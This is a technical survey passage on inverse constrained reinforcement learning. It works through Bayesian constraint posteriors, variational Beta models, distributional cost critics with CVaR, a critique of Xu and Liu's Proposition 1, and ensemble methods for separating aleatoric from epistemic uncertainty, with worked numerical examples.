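Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, drop the requirement that demonstrators be optimal and allow random transitions. Each candidate in their posterior consists of a set $C$ of forbidden states and a penalty $w$ for entering them. The likelihood, which Liu and colleagues set out in their survey, uses the causal-entropy policy from the previous section. With the penalty included in $Q$ and $V$, it has the form

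$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C, w) \;\propto\; \prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} e^{\,Q_{C,w}(s,a)\,-\,V_{C,w}(s)} .$$

With a finite penalty, entering a forbidden state is improbable but not impossible, so one mistake by the demonstrator lowers the probability of the true constraint without ruling it out. Because the formula multiplies the probabilities of individual decisions, the learner can also use partial trajectories and even unconnected state-action pairs. The transition probabilities of the recorded steps cancel because they are the same under every candidate constraint. An unlucky transition therefore does not lower the probability of a constraint, provided that the data include the demonstrator's actions.

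A grid with 49 cells has about 560 trillion possible sets of forbidden cells, far too many to score one by one, so the learner uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) describes such a walk for a related method that learns from ranked demonstrations. Each step either switches one constraint on or off or changes one penalty. The walk accepts the change if it raises the likelihood, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. The 2022 method is slow because it needs a new policy for each candidate it scores. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose several remedies, including inferring constraints separately in parts of the domain and then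 combining them.

They report more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods produced. As in the work of Chou and colleagues, the spread of their posterior reflects epistemic uncertainty. However, this spread depends on an assumption about aleatoric noise, because the likelihood must specify how often demonstrators make mistakes.

### Three detours and one crossing

An example shows how much this assumption matters. A shortcut crosses a cell that may be forbidden, and taking it is worth 1 more than taking a detour. The learner initially assigns probability 0.5 to the cell being forbidden. It observes where demonstrators went but not what they intended, and a demonstrator who intends to take the detour slips into the cell with probability 0.05.

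Suppose the demonstrators are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose each permitted option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{value}}$. A larger $\beta$ describes more careful demonstrators. With $\beta = 1$ and the cell open, they intend the shortcut with probability $e/(1+e) = 0.731$ and the detour with probability $1/(1+e) = 0.269$. If the cell is forbidden, they always intend the detour.

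A clean detour, without a slip, has probability 0.95 if the cell is forbidden and $0.95/(1+e)$ if it is open. Each one therefore multiplies the odds that the cell is forbidden by $1+e$, or 3.72, and three of them give odds of

$$(1+e)^3 \approx 51 \text{ to } 1,$$

a probability of 0.98. A fourth demonstrator then crosses the cell. If the cell is forbidden, this must be a slip, with probability 0.05. If the cell is open, the demonstrator may have meant to cross or may have slipped, with a total probability of $0.731 + 0.269 \times 0.05 = 0.745$. The crossing multiplies the odds by $0.05/0.745 \approx 0.067$. They fall to about 3.5 to 1, and the probability that the cell is forbidden falls to 0.78.

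The sampler produces the same number by switching between "open" and "forbidden". It always accepts a switch from "open" to "forbidden" and accepts the reverse switch with probability $1/3.45 = 0.29$, so it spends $1/1.29$, or 78%, of its time at "forbidden".

The variance formula also applies to the learner's prediction of whether the next demonstrator will enter the cell. The epistemic part of the variance rises from 0.009 after the three detours to 0.084 after the crossing. More data lower epistemic uncertainty on average, but a single surprising demonstration can raise it.

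Other assumptions about the noise lead to quite different conclusions from the same four runs.

| Assumed β | Assumed slip probability | Probability forbidden after three detours | After one crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 |

With a slip probability of zero, the posterior behaves like the all-or-nothing likelihood of 2019 and 2020. A finite penalty prevents this even without slips. If the penalty for entering the forbidden cell is 4, the shortcut's total reward is 3 lower than the detour's, and a demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ takes the shortcut by mistake 4.7% of the time. The four runs then give a probability of 0.74, close to the 0.78 with slips, so a 5% slip rate and a 5% mistake rate affect this posterior in nearly the same way.

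The value of $\beta$ sets how fast epistemic uncertainty shrinks. If every demonstrator takes a clean detour, the learner passes 99% certainty after two runs with $\beta = 4$, after four with $\beta = 1$ and after six with $\beta = 0.25$. A detour is stronger evidence of a blocked shortcut when the demonstrator is careful, because an erratic demonstrator might have taken it anyway. If the true value is 0.25 but the learner assumes 1, then after three detours it puts the chance that the cell is open at 1.9%, when it should be 7.7%. The posterior is too narrow, and the learner cannot detect the error from the posterior alone. If the learner assumes 0.25 when the true value is 1, the posterior is too wide by the same amount, and the learner asks for demonstrations it does not need.

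In these cases a wrong noise level mainly changes the speed of learning. It can also change what the learner concludes. Suppose the cell is forbidden and demonstrators slip into it in 20% of runs, but the learner assumes a rate of 0.1%. Fifty typical runs contain forty clean detours and ten crossings. The detours are evidence that the cell is forbidden, but ten slips are extremely improbable at the assumed rate. The learner therefore ends with odds of several hundred thousand to one that the cell is open, and more data strengthen this wrong conclusion.

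The learner could also treat $\beta$ as unknown. If $\beta$ is initially equally likely to be 1 or 0.25, three detours give a probability of 0.95 that the cell is forbidden, which lies between the two fixed-$\beta$ answers. But detours around the doubtful cell are a poor way to learn $\beta$, because they could mean either that the cell is forbidden or that it is open and the demonstrators are erratic. Choices between two routes that both avoid the cell would separate these explanations.

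### A Beta distribution for each state-action pair

Sampling whole sets of forbidden states does not extend easily to continuous spaces. For the robots and cars in their benchmark, Liu and colleagues therefore proposed variational ICRL, in which a neural network outputs a distribution over feasibility for each state-action pair. It is a Beta distribution, a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, here written $a$ and $b$:

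$$\phi(s,a) \sim \mathrm{Beta}(a,b), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{ab}{(a+b)^2\,(a+b+1)} .$$

When a Beta distribution describes an unknown rate, $a+b$ works as a count of the evidence. A flat prior is Beta(1, 1), each observation adds 1 to $a$ or $b$, and the distribution narrows. For the cell that demonstrators passed 400 times and entered 20 times, the posterior for the entry rate is Beta(21, 381). Liu and colleagues say their distribution captures the epistemic uncertainty in the demonstrations, so it should narrow as demonstrations accumulate and stay wide where there are none. But their network computes $a$ and $b$ from the state and action alone, without a count of the data, so any such behaviour has to come from training.

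Training maximizes a standard objective for approximate posteriors,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\phi)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p\big),$$

where $q$ is the network's distribution, $p$ is the prior, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $q$ has moved from $p$. In the exact version, the likelihood term grows with the number of demonstrations while the KL term counts once for each unknown. The data therefore gradually outweigh the prior, and $q$ narrows. To train on small batches, Liu and colleagues replace the KL term with a sum over the state-action pairs in the data. Now both terms grow together. If a pair occurs $n$ times and each occurrence contributes $\ell(\phi)$ to the log-likelihood, the two versions are

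$$n\,\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(\phi)] - \mathrm{KL}(q\|p) \qquad \text{and} \qquad n\,\big(\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(\phi)] - \mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\big).$$

The best $q$ depends on $n$ only in the exact version. Suppose, for example, that the prior is flat and each occurrence contributes $\log\phi$, ignoring the normalizing term. After 100 occurrences, the exact posterior is Beta(101, 1), with mean 0.99 and standard deviation 0.01. The summed version gives Beta(2, 1), with mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.24, whether there is one occurrence or 100. New demonstrations that visit different places can still change the network's output, but copying every record a hundred times would not narrow the posterior.

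The objective does not make the distribution widen away from the data either. A pair that appears in neither the demonstrations nor the planner's runs adds nothing to the KL sum, so nothing pulls its distribution back to the prior. The network extrapolates from the pairs it was trained on and may produce Beta(30, 1), which implies near certainty that the action is allowed, even in an unvisited region. Yet the survey by Liu and colleagues locates epistemic uncertainty at these unvisited pairs. The width of the Beta distribution thus depends on the prior, the fit at visited pairs and the network's extrapolation, and does not reliably measure how much evidence the learner has.

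The published tests measure how methods perform under noise, not whether the inferred distributions narrow with more demonstrations. Liu and colleagues made simulated demonstrators take random actions so that 20%, 50% or 80% of their trajectories broke the constraint. As this share rose, the methods they compared broke the constraint more often. The most robust was a maximum-entropy method with a single estimate, not the variational method. They also added random noise to the robots' movements. The methods generally tolerated noise up to a standard deviation of about 0.1, and moderate noise helped some single-estimate methods by making their constraints stricter. Neither experiment varied the number of demonstrations.

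On seven-by-seven grids, variational ICRL and two other methods mostly matched the demonstrators' behaviour, but the learned constraints usually covered more cells than the true ones. A good posterior would have been wide over the extra cells, since the demonstrations could not show whether those cells were forbidden or just unused.

Evidence from reward inference is another reason for caution about the widths of variational posteriors. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a different variational method, used to infer rewards, gave uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing which demonstrations to request. Its experiments used Markov chain Monte Carlo instead.

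### What the mean leaves out

Even a correct posterior helps a planner only if the planner receives more than the posterior mean. Liu and colleagues write that their agent must satisfy every constraint sampled from the distribution, which makes it cautious. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses a chosen quantile of the Beta distribution, instead describes earlier Bayesian methods as returning the mean constraint as a point estimate.

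Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both have a mean of 0.5, so a planner that uses only the mean assigns a cost of 0.5 in both cases. But the standard deviation is 0.29 for the first and 0.05 for the second, and the probability that the true cost exceeds 0.7 is 30% for the first and less than 0.01% for the second. The mean is enough to keep the expected sum of costs within a budget, but avoiding a true cost far above the mean, or deciding where another demonstration would help, also requires the width of the distribution.

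The mean also discards the correlations between cells. Suppose exactly one of the three bottom cells of the small grid is forbidden, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each cell then has a mean feasibility of 2/3. Anwar and colleagues' product rule gives the route through all three a feasibility of $(2/3)^3 \approx 0.30$, so the planner treats the route as partly open, although every constraint in the posterior closes it. Sampling the cells separately does not fix this, because about 30% of the samples would leave all three open. The learner has to sample whole constraints, as Papadimitriou and colleagues' method does, and pass them to the planner intact.

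Chou and colleagues' arm experiment gives some idea of how much extra movement ignoring such links can cause. Their planner, which sampled whole boxes, reached its goal after 8.19 radians of joint movement. An optimistic planner that treated the segments of its route map as unrelated needed 143.31 radians, because each collision ruled out only one segment and it then tried the neighbouring ones.

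## Predicting the whole distribution of cost

The posteriors published from 2020 to 2023 represent uncertainty about which constraint is correct. Even when the constraint is known exactly, the cost of a run is uncertain because transitions and the planner's own random choices vary. The usual budget limits only the average cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports that policies trained with one standard algorithm on a simulated navigation task had a mean cost of 19, within the budget of 25 per episode, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. A planner with a distributional cost critic can limit these high-cost outcomes as well as the average.

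### The distributional Bellman equation

Let $Z(s)$ be the total discounted cost from state $s$ onwards under a fixed policy. It is a random variable, and it satisfies the distributional Bellman equation

$$Z(s) \overset{D}{=} C(s,A) + \gamma Z(S'),$$

where $A$ is the action the policy draws, $C$ is the immediate cost, $S'$ is the random next state, and $D$ means that both sides have the same distribution. To draw a total for $s$, one draws an action and its cost, draws a next state, and adds a discounted draw of the total from there. The ordinary Bellman equation takes the expectation of both sides and keeps only the mean. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) brought the distributional version into deep reinforcement learning, and cites work from 2010 that had already studied it for risk-sensitive learning.

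Suppose a walkway passes a hole, and an agent on the walkway slips in with probability 0.1. Slipping in has a cost of 10, and nothing else has a cost. Without discounting, the total future cost is 10 from the hole and 0 from the far side, so from the walkway it is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The mean is 1, the same as for a road with a fixed toll of 1.

A neural network can represent such a distribution by its quantiles. The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value that the cost stays at or below with probability $\tau$. With ten quantiles at levels 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the correct output for the walkway is nine zeros and one 10.

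The network learns these values by quantile regression, which minimizes

$$\rho_\tau(z-q) = (z-q)\,\big(\tau - \mathbb{1}[z<q]\big)$$

for an observed total $z$ and an estimate $q$. An observation above the estimate raises it by a step proportional to $\tau$, and an observation below lowers it by a step proportional to $1-\tau$. If the estimate for level 0.95 currently stands at 4, a tenth of the observations push it up with strength 0.95 and nine tenths push it down with strength 0.05. The upward push is 0.095 on average and the downward push 0.045, so the estimate climbs until it reaches 10. For level 0.75 the pushes are 0.075 up and 0.225 down, and the estimate sinks to 0.

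The learner need not wait for a run to end before it updates. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with cost $c$, it treats each value $c + \gamma q_j(s')$ as an observed total and adjusts every quantile of $s$ against all of them:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \rho_{\tau_i}\big(c + \gamma q_j(s') - q_i(s)\big).$$

Over many crossings, about a tenth of the targets come from the hole, which is how transition noise enters the prediction. Most implementations use the Huber variant of the loss, which replaces the sharp corner at zero with a smooth curve.

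The planner can then read the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) from the quantiles by averaging the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them. On the walkway, the worst quarter of outcomes consists of the 10% that cost 10 and another 15% that cost nothing, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.25} = \frac{0.1 \times 10 + 0.15 \times 0}{0.25} = 4, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_{0.95} = \frac{0.1 \times 10}{0.95} \approx 1.05 .$$

For the toll road, CVaR is 1 at every level. A planner with $\alpha = 0.25$ therefore assigns the walkway four times the cost of the toll road, while one with $\alpha = 0.95$ assigns them nearly equal costs.

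The number of quantiles limits how rare an event the critic can represent. With 64 evenly spaced quantile levels, the highest is about 0.992. If the cost is 1,000 with probability 0.5% and zero otherwise, its mean is 5, but all 64 exact quantiles are zero, and so is any CVaR computed from them.

### A safety critic for known costs

In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) required a constrained planner to keep CVaR within budget. Their longer paper, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022), compares two ways of predicting the cost distribution. In both papers, the agent observes the true cost of each step, so there is no constraint to infer. A critic estimates the distribution of total cost for each state and action, and a policy counts as safe if the CVaR stays within the budget at every step. Setting $\alpha = 1$ recovers the ordinary limit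 on the mean.

The simpler critic learns only a mean and a variance and assumes a normal distribution, for which

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \text{mean} + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha} \times \text{standard deviation},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The other critic uses quantile regression. The walkway, with mean 1 and standard deviation 3, shows what the normal assumption does to a rare, large cost.

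| α | True CVaR | CVaR under a normal assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.39 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4.81 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.26 |

The normal critic overestimates the risk at moderate levels and underestimates it in the far tail, where a cautious user most needs an accurate estimate. Yang and colleagues also warn that the normal critic may underestimate the cost, and they found that the quantile critic controlled risk better when costs were not normally distributed.

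A planner that relies on its critic has another weakness. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that Yang and colleagues' method sets the penalty on cost from the critic's estimate of risk. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too low and the agent keeps violating the constraint. The 2026 method sets the penalty from the costs of completed runs instead.

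### Distributional Lagrange Policy Optimization

Xu and Liu brought the distributional critic into ICRL in 2024, as the planning half of an algorithm whose other half handles scarce demonstrations. They call the planner Distributional Lagrange Policy Optimization. It solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \beta\, H[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)]\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le \varepsilon ,$$

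where $\beta$ weights the randomness of the policy and $c$ is the cost that the constraint network has learned. Only the cost side is risk-sensitive. Xu and Liu argue that a risk measure on the whole objective can make an agent so conservative that it stops collecting reward.

Their definition of CVaR lets the planner reweight trajectories, multiplying the probability of any one by at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.25$ the planner can give a bad trajectory up to four times its original probability, but at $\alpha = 0.95$ only about 1.05 times.

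Each round starts with the current policy collecting runs. For each step, the program computes a cost advantage, which estimates how much worse the run went than the critic expected:

$$A^c_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\kappa)^k \Big[ c_{t+k} + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(Z(s_{t+k+1})\big) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(Z(s_{t+k})\big) \Big].$$

The constant $\kappa$, which is 0.9 or 0.95 in the robot tasks, sets how far ahead the estimate relies on observed costs. The program then shifts the policy towards actions for which the reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times the cost advantage is high, where $\lambda$ is the weight on cost. It uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that keeps each change to the policy small. Finally, the program updates the critics and $\lambda$.

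This advantage counts a risk in full only if the outcome stays undecided for some time after the action. In the example of the toll road and the walkway, suppose the agent takes the walkway and its next step decides the outcome. It lands either in the hole, where CVaR is 10, or on the far side, where it is 0. These values average to 1 over many runs, so the walkway's advantage is no worse than the toll road's, whatever $\alpha$ is. If the outcome stays undecided for $n$ more steps, the critic assigns a CVaR of 4 to each state in between, and the walkway's effective cost becomes $4 - 3\kappa^n$. With $\kappa = 0.9$, this is 1.3 for one extra step and about 3 for ten. Yang and colleagues' critic takes the action as an input, so it would assign the full 4 in every case.

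The price update, as printed, minimizes

$$L_\lambda = \lambda\,\big(\bar c - \varepsilon\big),$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cost in the collected data. Minimizing this would lower the price whenever the policy overspends, so the sign is presumably a misprint. The use of average cost matters more, because the price then stops rising once the mean meets the budget, even if the CVaR is still above it. In Xu and Liu's experiments this makes little difference, since they set $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-8}$. Costs are never negative, so CVaR is at most the mean divided by $\alpha$, and a mean that is practically zero forces the CVaR to be practically zero too. With a budget of 1, however, the walkway would pass the price test while its CVaR was 4.

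The choice of $\alpha$ further limits how much risk aversion the experiments involve. Xu and Liu list $\alpha = 0.25$ for two of their five simulated robots, Half-Cheetah and Pendulum, and 0.95 for the other three, Ant, Walker and Swimmer. Under their definition, 0.95 is almost risk-neutral. They call the version with 0.25 "Averse", which fits that definition, although many authors use the opposite convention, in which 0.95 means the worst 5% of outcomes. The README of the released code, *Uncertainty-aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by Jasonxu1225, points to a separate configuration file for each task and noise level but does not give the risk levels.

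The instructions in the same README produce the demonstrations by training an agent with the true constraint and PPO-Lagrange, a method that limits only the average cost. Xu and Liu motivate their planner by the caution of human experts, which an imitator can reproduce only if it is also risk-sensitive. The simulated demonstrators' objective did not include this caution.

### Tests with the true constraint supplied

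In a full ICRL experiment, a better result could come from either the planner or the inferred constraint. Xu and Liu therefore also ran the planner with the true constraint on all five robots, adding random noise to the movements with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. They compared PPO-Lagrange with two versions of their planner, one using the mean of the predicted distribution and the other using CVaR. The CVaR version violated the constraint less often than the mean version in most cases, but it sometimes became so cautious that it collected little reward.

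They also looked at individual decisions in a grid with a known constraint. At one cell near the forbidden area, PPO-Lagrange moved left, while their planner moved up and left, which kept it further from that area. The critic predicted a higher mean and a higher variance for actions that came closer to the forbidden cells. Because the mean rose too, an accurate critic that predicted only the mean would also have picked up some of the danger.

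In Xu and Liu's wider experiments, more noise did not always make the learned policies worse. They suggest that weak noise barely affects the critic's predicted cost distribution, whereas strong noise widens it noticeably and makes the planner plan more cautiously. If so, risk-sensitive planning helps least where violations are rare, which is also where a limited number of quantiles is most likely to miss them.

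In later tests with known costs, the results depended heavily on the task. On a navigation task crowded with hazards, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint, including a critic with 32 quantiles and a CVaR penalty. As they tightened the constraints, the agents stopped earning reward, but the worst tenth of episodes still cost more than about 130 against a budget of 25. On two robots with a speed limit, a similar critic brought the tail within budget while keeping the reward. A version that used only the mean cost did the same, as did standard methods trained with a lower budget, so fewer violations on a robot task are weak evidence that the distributional critic was necessary. Tetteh and Fleming argue that the tail can be controlled where a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

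### Does Proposition 1 prove that the critic captures noise?

Xu and Liu support their critic with a theorem, Proposition 1, which is meant to show that the distributional Bellman equation captures the main sources of aleatoric uncertainty. They take it from Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Player Evaluation in Sports Game*, who use the same argument for rewards. The proof collects the random totals of all states in a vector $Z$ and the immediate costs in a vector $\bar C$, and writes

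$$Z = \bar C + \gamma P Z ,$$

where $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities. Solving for $Z$ gives $(I - \gamma P)^{-1}\bar C$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and hence an entropy of

$$H(Z) = H(\bar C) - \log\big|\det(I - \gamma P)\big| .$$

The problem is in the first line, which multiplies by $P$ and so averages the total costs of all possible next states. In the distributional Bellman equation, the agent moves to one next state and incurs the total cost from there. Averaging is correct for expected costs but not for distributions.

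A coin flip makes the difference visible. From a start state that costs nothing, the agent moves to $A$ or $B$ with equal probability and stays there. Each step costs 0 in $A$ and 1 in $B$, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The total from $B$ is 10, so the total from the start is either 0 or 9, with a standard deviation of 4.5. The proof's equation gives

$$Z(\text{start}) = 0 + 0.9\,\big(0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 10\big) = 4.5$$

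in every run, with no randomness at all.

The entropy formula fails the same test. Entropy for continuous variables is minus infinity if the total can take only a fixed set of values, so the comparison needs a little noise in the costs, equally small in $A$ and $B$. The true total from the start then has two narrow peaks, near 0 and 9, and its entropy is $\log 2$ higher than if the agent always went to the same place. The formula gives no difference, because $\det(I - \gamma P)$ is $1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ whether the coin is fair, biased or always lands the same way.

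Proposition 1 therefore does not show that the critic captures transition noise, but this general claim still follows from the correct equation. A critic trained on sampled next states receives targets near 0 in half its visits and near 9 in the other half, and with enough data it learns both peaks. Xu and Liu's training equation mixes the distributions of the next states in this way, so the error affects their theorem but not their algorithm.

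### When the predicted spread is wrong

A trained critic may still predict a distribution far from the correct one, especially where it has little data. Liu and colleagues tested this with a critic that predicted the distribution of future goals after each shot in professional ice hockey. They divided the rink into 25 regions and compared the predicted and actual aleatoric uncertainty in each. The error was larger in regions with fewer training shots, with a correlation of −0.76. To address this, they used a separate model to estimate how common each situation is and discarded predictions for rare ones.

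Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested learned distributions of reward by restarting simulated games from saved states. He chose states where the network's predictions implied that its two best actions differed in risk, and simulated 2,000 futures for each action. Across three kinds of distributional agent and three small games, the futures refuted 40% to 95% of the strongest such predictions and confirmed almost none. In some states from one game, the agent had already lost the ball and every future gave the same reward, yet the network predicted wide distributions.

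The same test confirmed 97% of predictions in a corridor built to contain gambles of known size, so these networks can learn risk where it is large and visible. Using the predictions to choose the safer action had mixed results. In one game the quantile agent chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 44% for a rule that ignored risk, but in another it chose correctly 34% of the time, compared with 63% for the rule. Prasad studied rewards in games rather than costs in robots, and his games contained few real differences in risk. But a constraint learner can run the same check in any simulator that allows restarts, before a planner uses the predicted spread.

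### Ensembles of distributional critics

The spread of a single critic thus mixes noise in the world with errors from lack of data. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed separating the two by training several critics and comparing them quantile by quantile. If $q_{k,i}$ is quantile $i$ according to critic $k$, then

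$$\text{aleatoric} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_k[q_{k,i}]\big), \qquad \text{epistemic} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_k(q_{k,i})\big].$$

The aleatoric part is the variance of the quantiles after each is averaged across the networks. The epistemic part is the variance across networks at each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. The two parts add up to the total variance. Two networks are enough for unbiased estimates of both. Half the mean squared difference between their quantiles estimates the epistemic part, and the covariance of their quantiles estimates the aleatoric part.

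Clements and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a cliff. The route along the edge had an expected return of 4.8 but a 5% risk of wind blowing the agent off, while the safe route always returned 4. Their agent avoided actions with high aleatoric uncertainty and explored those with high epistemic uncertainty. Over 30 training runs, it fell less often than an otherwise identical agent that used the spread of a single critic. That second agent overestimated the noise and took longer to find the safe route. They acknowledge as a limitation that the epistemic score reflects uncertainty about the next training target rather than about the whole remaining run.

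Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, applied the idea to a simulated truck crossing a junction with blocked views. They trained ten critics, each with a fixed random network added to its output so that the critics' estimates differ in situations the training data do not cover. When either kind of uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the truck stops before the junction if it still can.

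| Limit on aleatoric uncertainty | Limit on epistemic uncertainty | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Tightening the aleatoric limit alone removed the last collisions but added 24 seconds to each crossing. Adding an epistemic limit also removed them, and added less than two seconds. This is good evidence that the two scores carry different information, at least in this simulator. In another test, the other vehicles drove at up to 25 metres per second, compared with a maximum of 15 in the truck's training. A strict epistemic limit kept collisions from rising.

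Hoel and colleagues instead define the epistemic part as the variance of the critics' means. The choice of definition matters in the earlier example of two equally probable models of a route, where the cost is always 5 under one model and either 0 or 10 under the other.

| Definition | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|
| Law of total variance | 12.5 | 0 |
| Clements and colleagues | 6.25 | 6.25 |
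| Hoel and colleagues | 6.25 | 0 |

Only Clements and colleagues' definition reflects the disagreement between the models. Hoel and colleagues' two parts add up to half of the total variance, and neither includes the disagreement about the shape of the distribution.

### Newer uses of disagreement

Recent methods differ mainly in how they use the disagreement. *RACER* (2024) combines an ensemble of distributional critics with CVaR to make a fast-driving robot more cautious where the critics disagree, and raises the robot's speed limits as it learns. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) computes both kinds of uncertainty from an ensemble and uses them to adjust how much slack a car's safety controller allows. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses Clements and colleagues' decomposition to choose which past experiences an agent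 trains on again.

Other methods treat disagreement between critics as a reason to explore. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends Yang and colleagues' planner, which could settle on a poor policy because it avoided everything uncertain. While collecting data, the new agent assumes that uncertain actions have higher reward and lower cost than the average critic predicts. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, lower each cost quantile in proportion to the critics' disagreement about it, then average the highest quantiles to get an optimistic cost. They also shorten exploratory steps that would take the expected cost over budget, which the 2025 method does not do. They note that this safeguard works only if the cost estimates are reliable, which is least likely early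 in training.

Averaging several critics does not guarantee good estimates. In Prasad's audit, an ensemble of five critics lowered the share of refuted predictions from 95% to 81% in one game and from 95% to 57% in another, but only from 100% to 98% in the third. *BCPPO* (2026), which penalizes disagreement among critics that estimate mean cost, cautions that disagreement can come from limited data or unstable training and does not prove that an action is unsafe.

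In constraint inference, a critic is trained on the learned cost as if it were correct, so the spread of its predicted distribution doesn't show how uncertain the constraint is. Training ten critics on the same learned cost doesn't help, because they can differ only in how they predict that cost will accumulate. Suppose the agent no longer slips but must cross a cell that has a 0.1 probability of being forbidden, and crossing a forbidden cell costs 10. A constraint model that outputs the mean gives the cell a cost of 1, and every well-trained critic predicts exactly 1. The critics' predictions reflect uncertainty about the constraint only if each critic is trained on a different constraint drawn from the posterior.

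| Source of the 10% chance of a cost of 10 | Predictions of ten critics | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slipping into a hole | All predict 10 with probability 0.1 | 9 | 0 |
| Doubt about the constraint, with one mean cost for all critics | All predict 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubt about the constraint, with one sampled constraint per critic | Nine predict 0 and one predicts 10 | 0 | 9 |

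Clements, Hoel, Li, Tetteh and their co-authors worked with rewards or costs supplied by the simulator, so there was no uncertainty of this kind for their ensembles to measure. Xu and Liu's planner has a single cost critic and corresponds to the middle row. They address uncertainty about the constraint separately, by generating additional trajectories to train the constraint model.

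## Modelling both kinds in one algorithm, 2024

The planner with the distributional cost critic is one of the two parts of Uncertainty-aware ICRL, which Xu and Liu presented as the first ICRL method to handle both kinds of uncertainty. By their account, causal-entropy methods handle only aleatoric uncertainty and posterior methods only epistemic uncertainty. The other part is a new way of training the constraint model, meant to deal with the shortage of demonstrations.

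### The loop

Before the loop begins, a generator learns to imitate the demonstrations. Each round then has four steps.

1. The planner improves its policy under the current learned cost, using the risk-sensitive limit.
2. The new policy collects runs in the environment, and a second generator learns to imitate those runs.
3. The generators produce extra trajectories, some resembling demonstrations and some resembling the planner's runs. The program adds them to the matching sets of recorded data.
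4. The constraint model trains on the two enlarged sets, raising feasibility on the first and lowering it on the second.

The loop ends when the planner's runs match the demonstrations. The algorithm differs from the method Anwar and colleagues published in 2021 mainly in the risk-sensitive planner, the generators and one extra term in the fourth step.

The constraint model also uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. Each run therefore uses a slightly different network, and several runs give several draws of the constraint. Xu and Liu treat these draws as samples from an approximate posterior. This takes much less computation than training separate networks, but the spread of the draws depends on the fraction of units switched off, which the user chooses. The paper's list of main settings gives neither this fraction nor the number of draws.

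### The penalty on disagreement

Let $p_m(\tau)$ be the feasibility of trajectory $\tau$ according to draw $m$, let $\bar p(\tau)$ be the average over $M$ draws, and let $H(p)$ be the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$. The mutual information measure is then

$$I(\tau) = H\big(\bar p(\tau)\big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big(p_m(\tau)\big).$$

While exploring, the planner may reach trajectories $\bar\tau$ outside the training data, and Xu and Liu want this score to be low for them. They therefore start from an objective that subtracts $\alpha I(\bar\tau)$ from the usual likelihood, where $\alpha$ is a weight.

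They then drop the first entropy, $H(\bar p)$, on the ground that it does not depend on the constraint model's parameters. With $\mathcal{D}^+$ and $\mathcal{P}^+$ for the enlarged sets of demonstrations and planner's runs, the final objective to maximize is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\Big[\operatorname{mean}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\log p_m(\tau) - \operatorname{mean}_{\mathcal{P}^+}\log p_m(\tau) + \alpha\,H\big(p_m(\bar\tau)\big)\Big].$$

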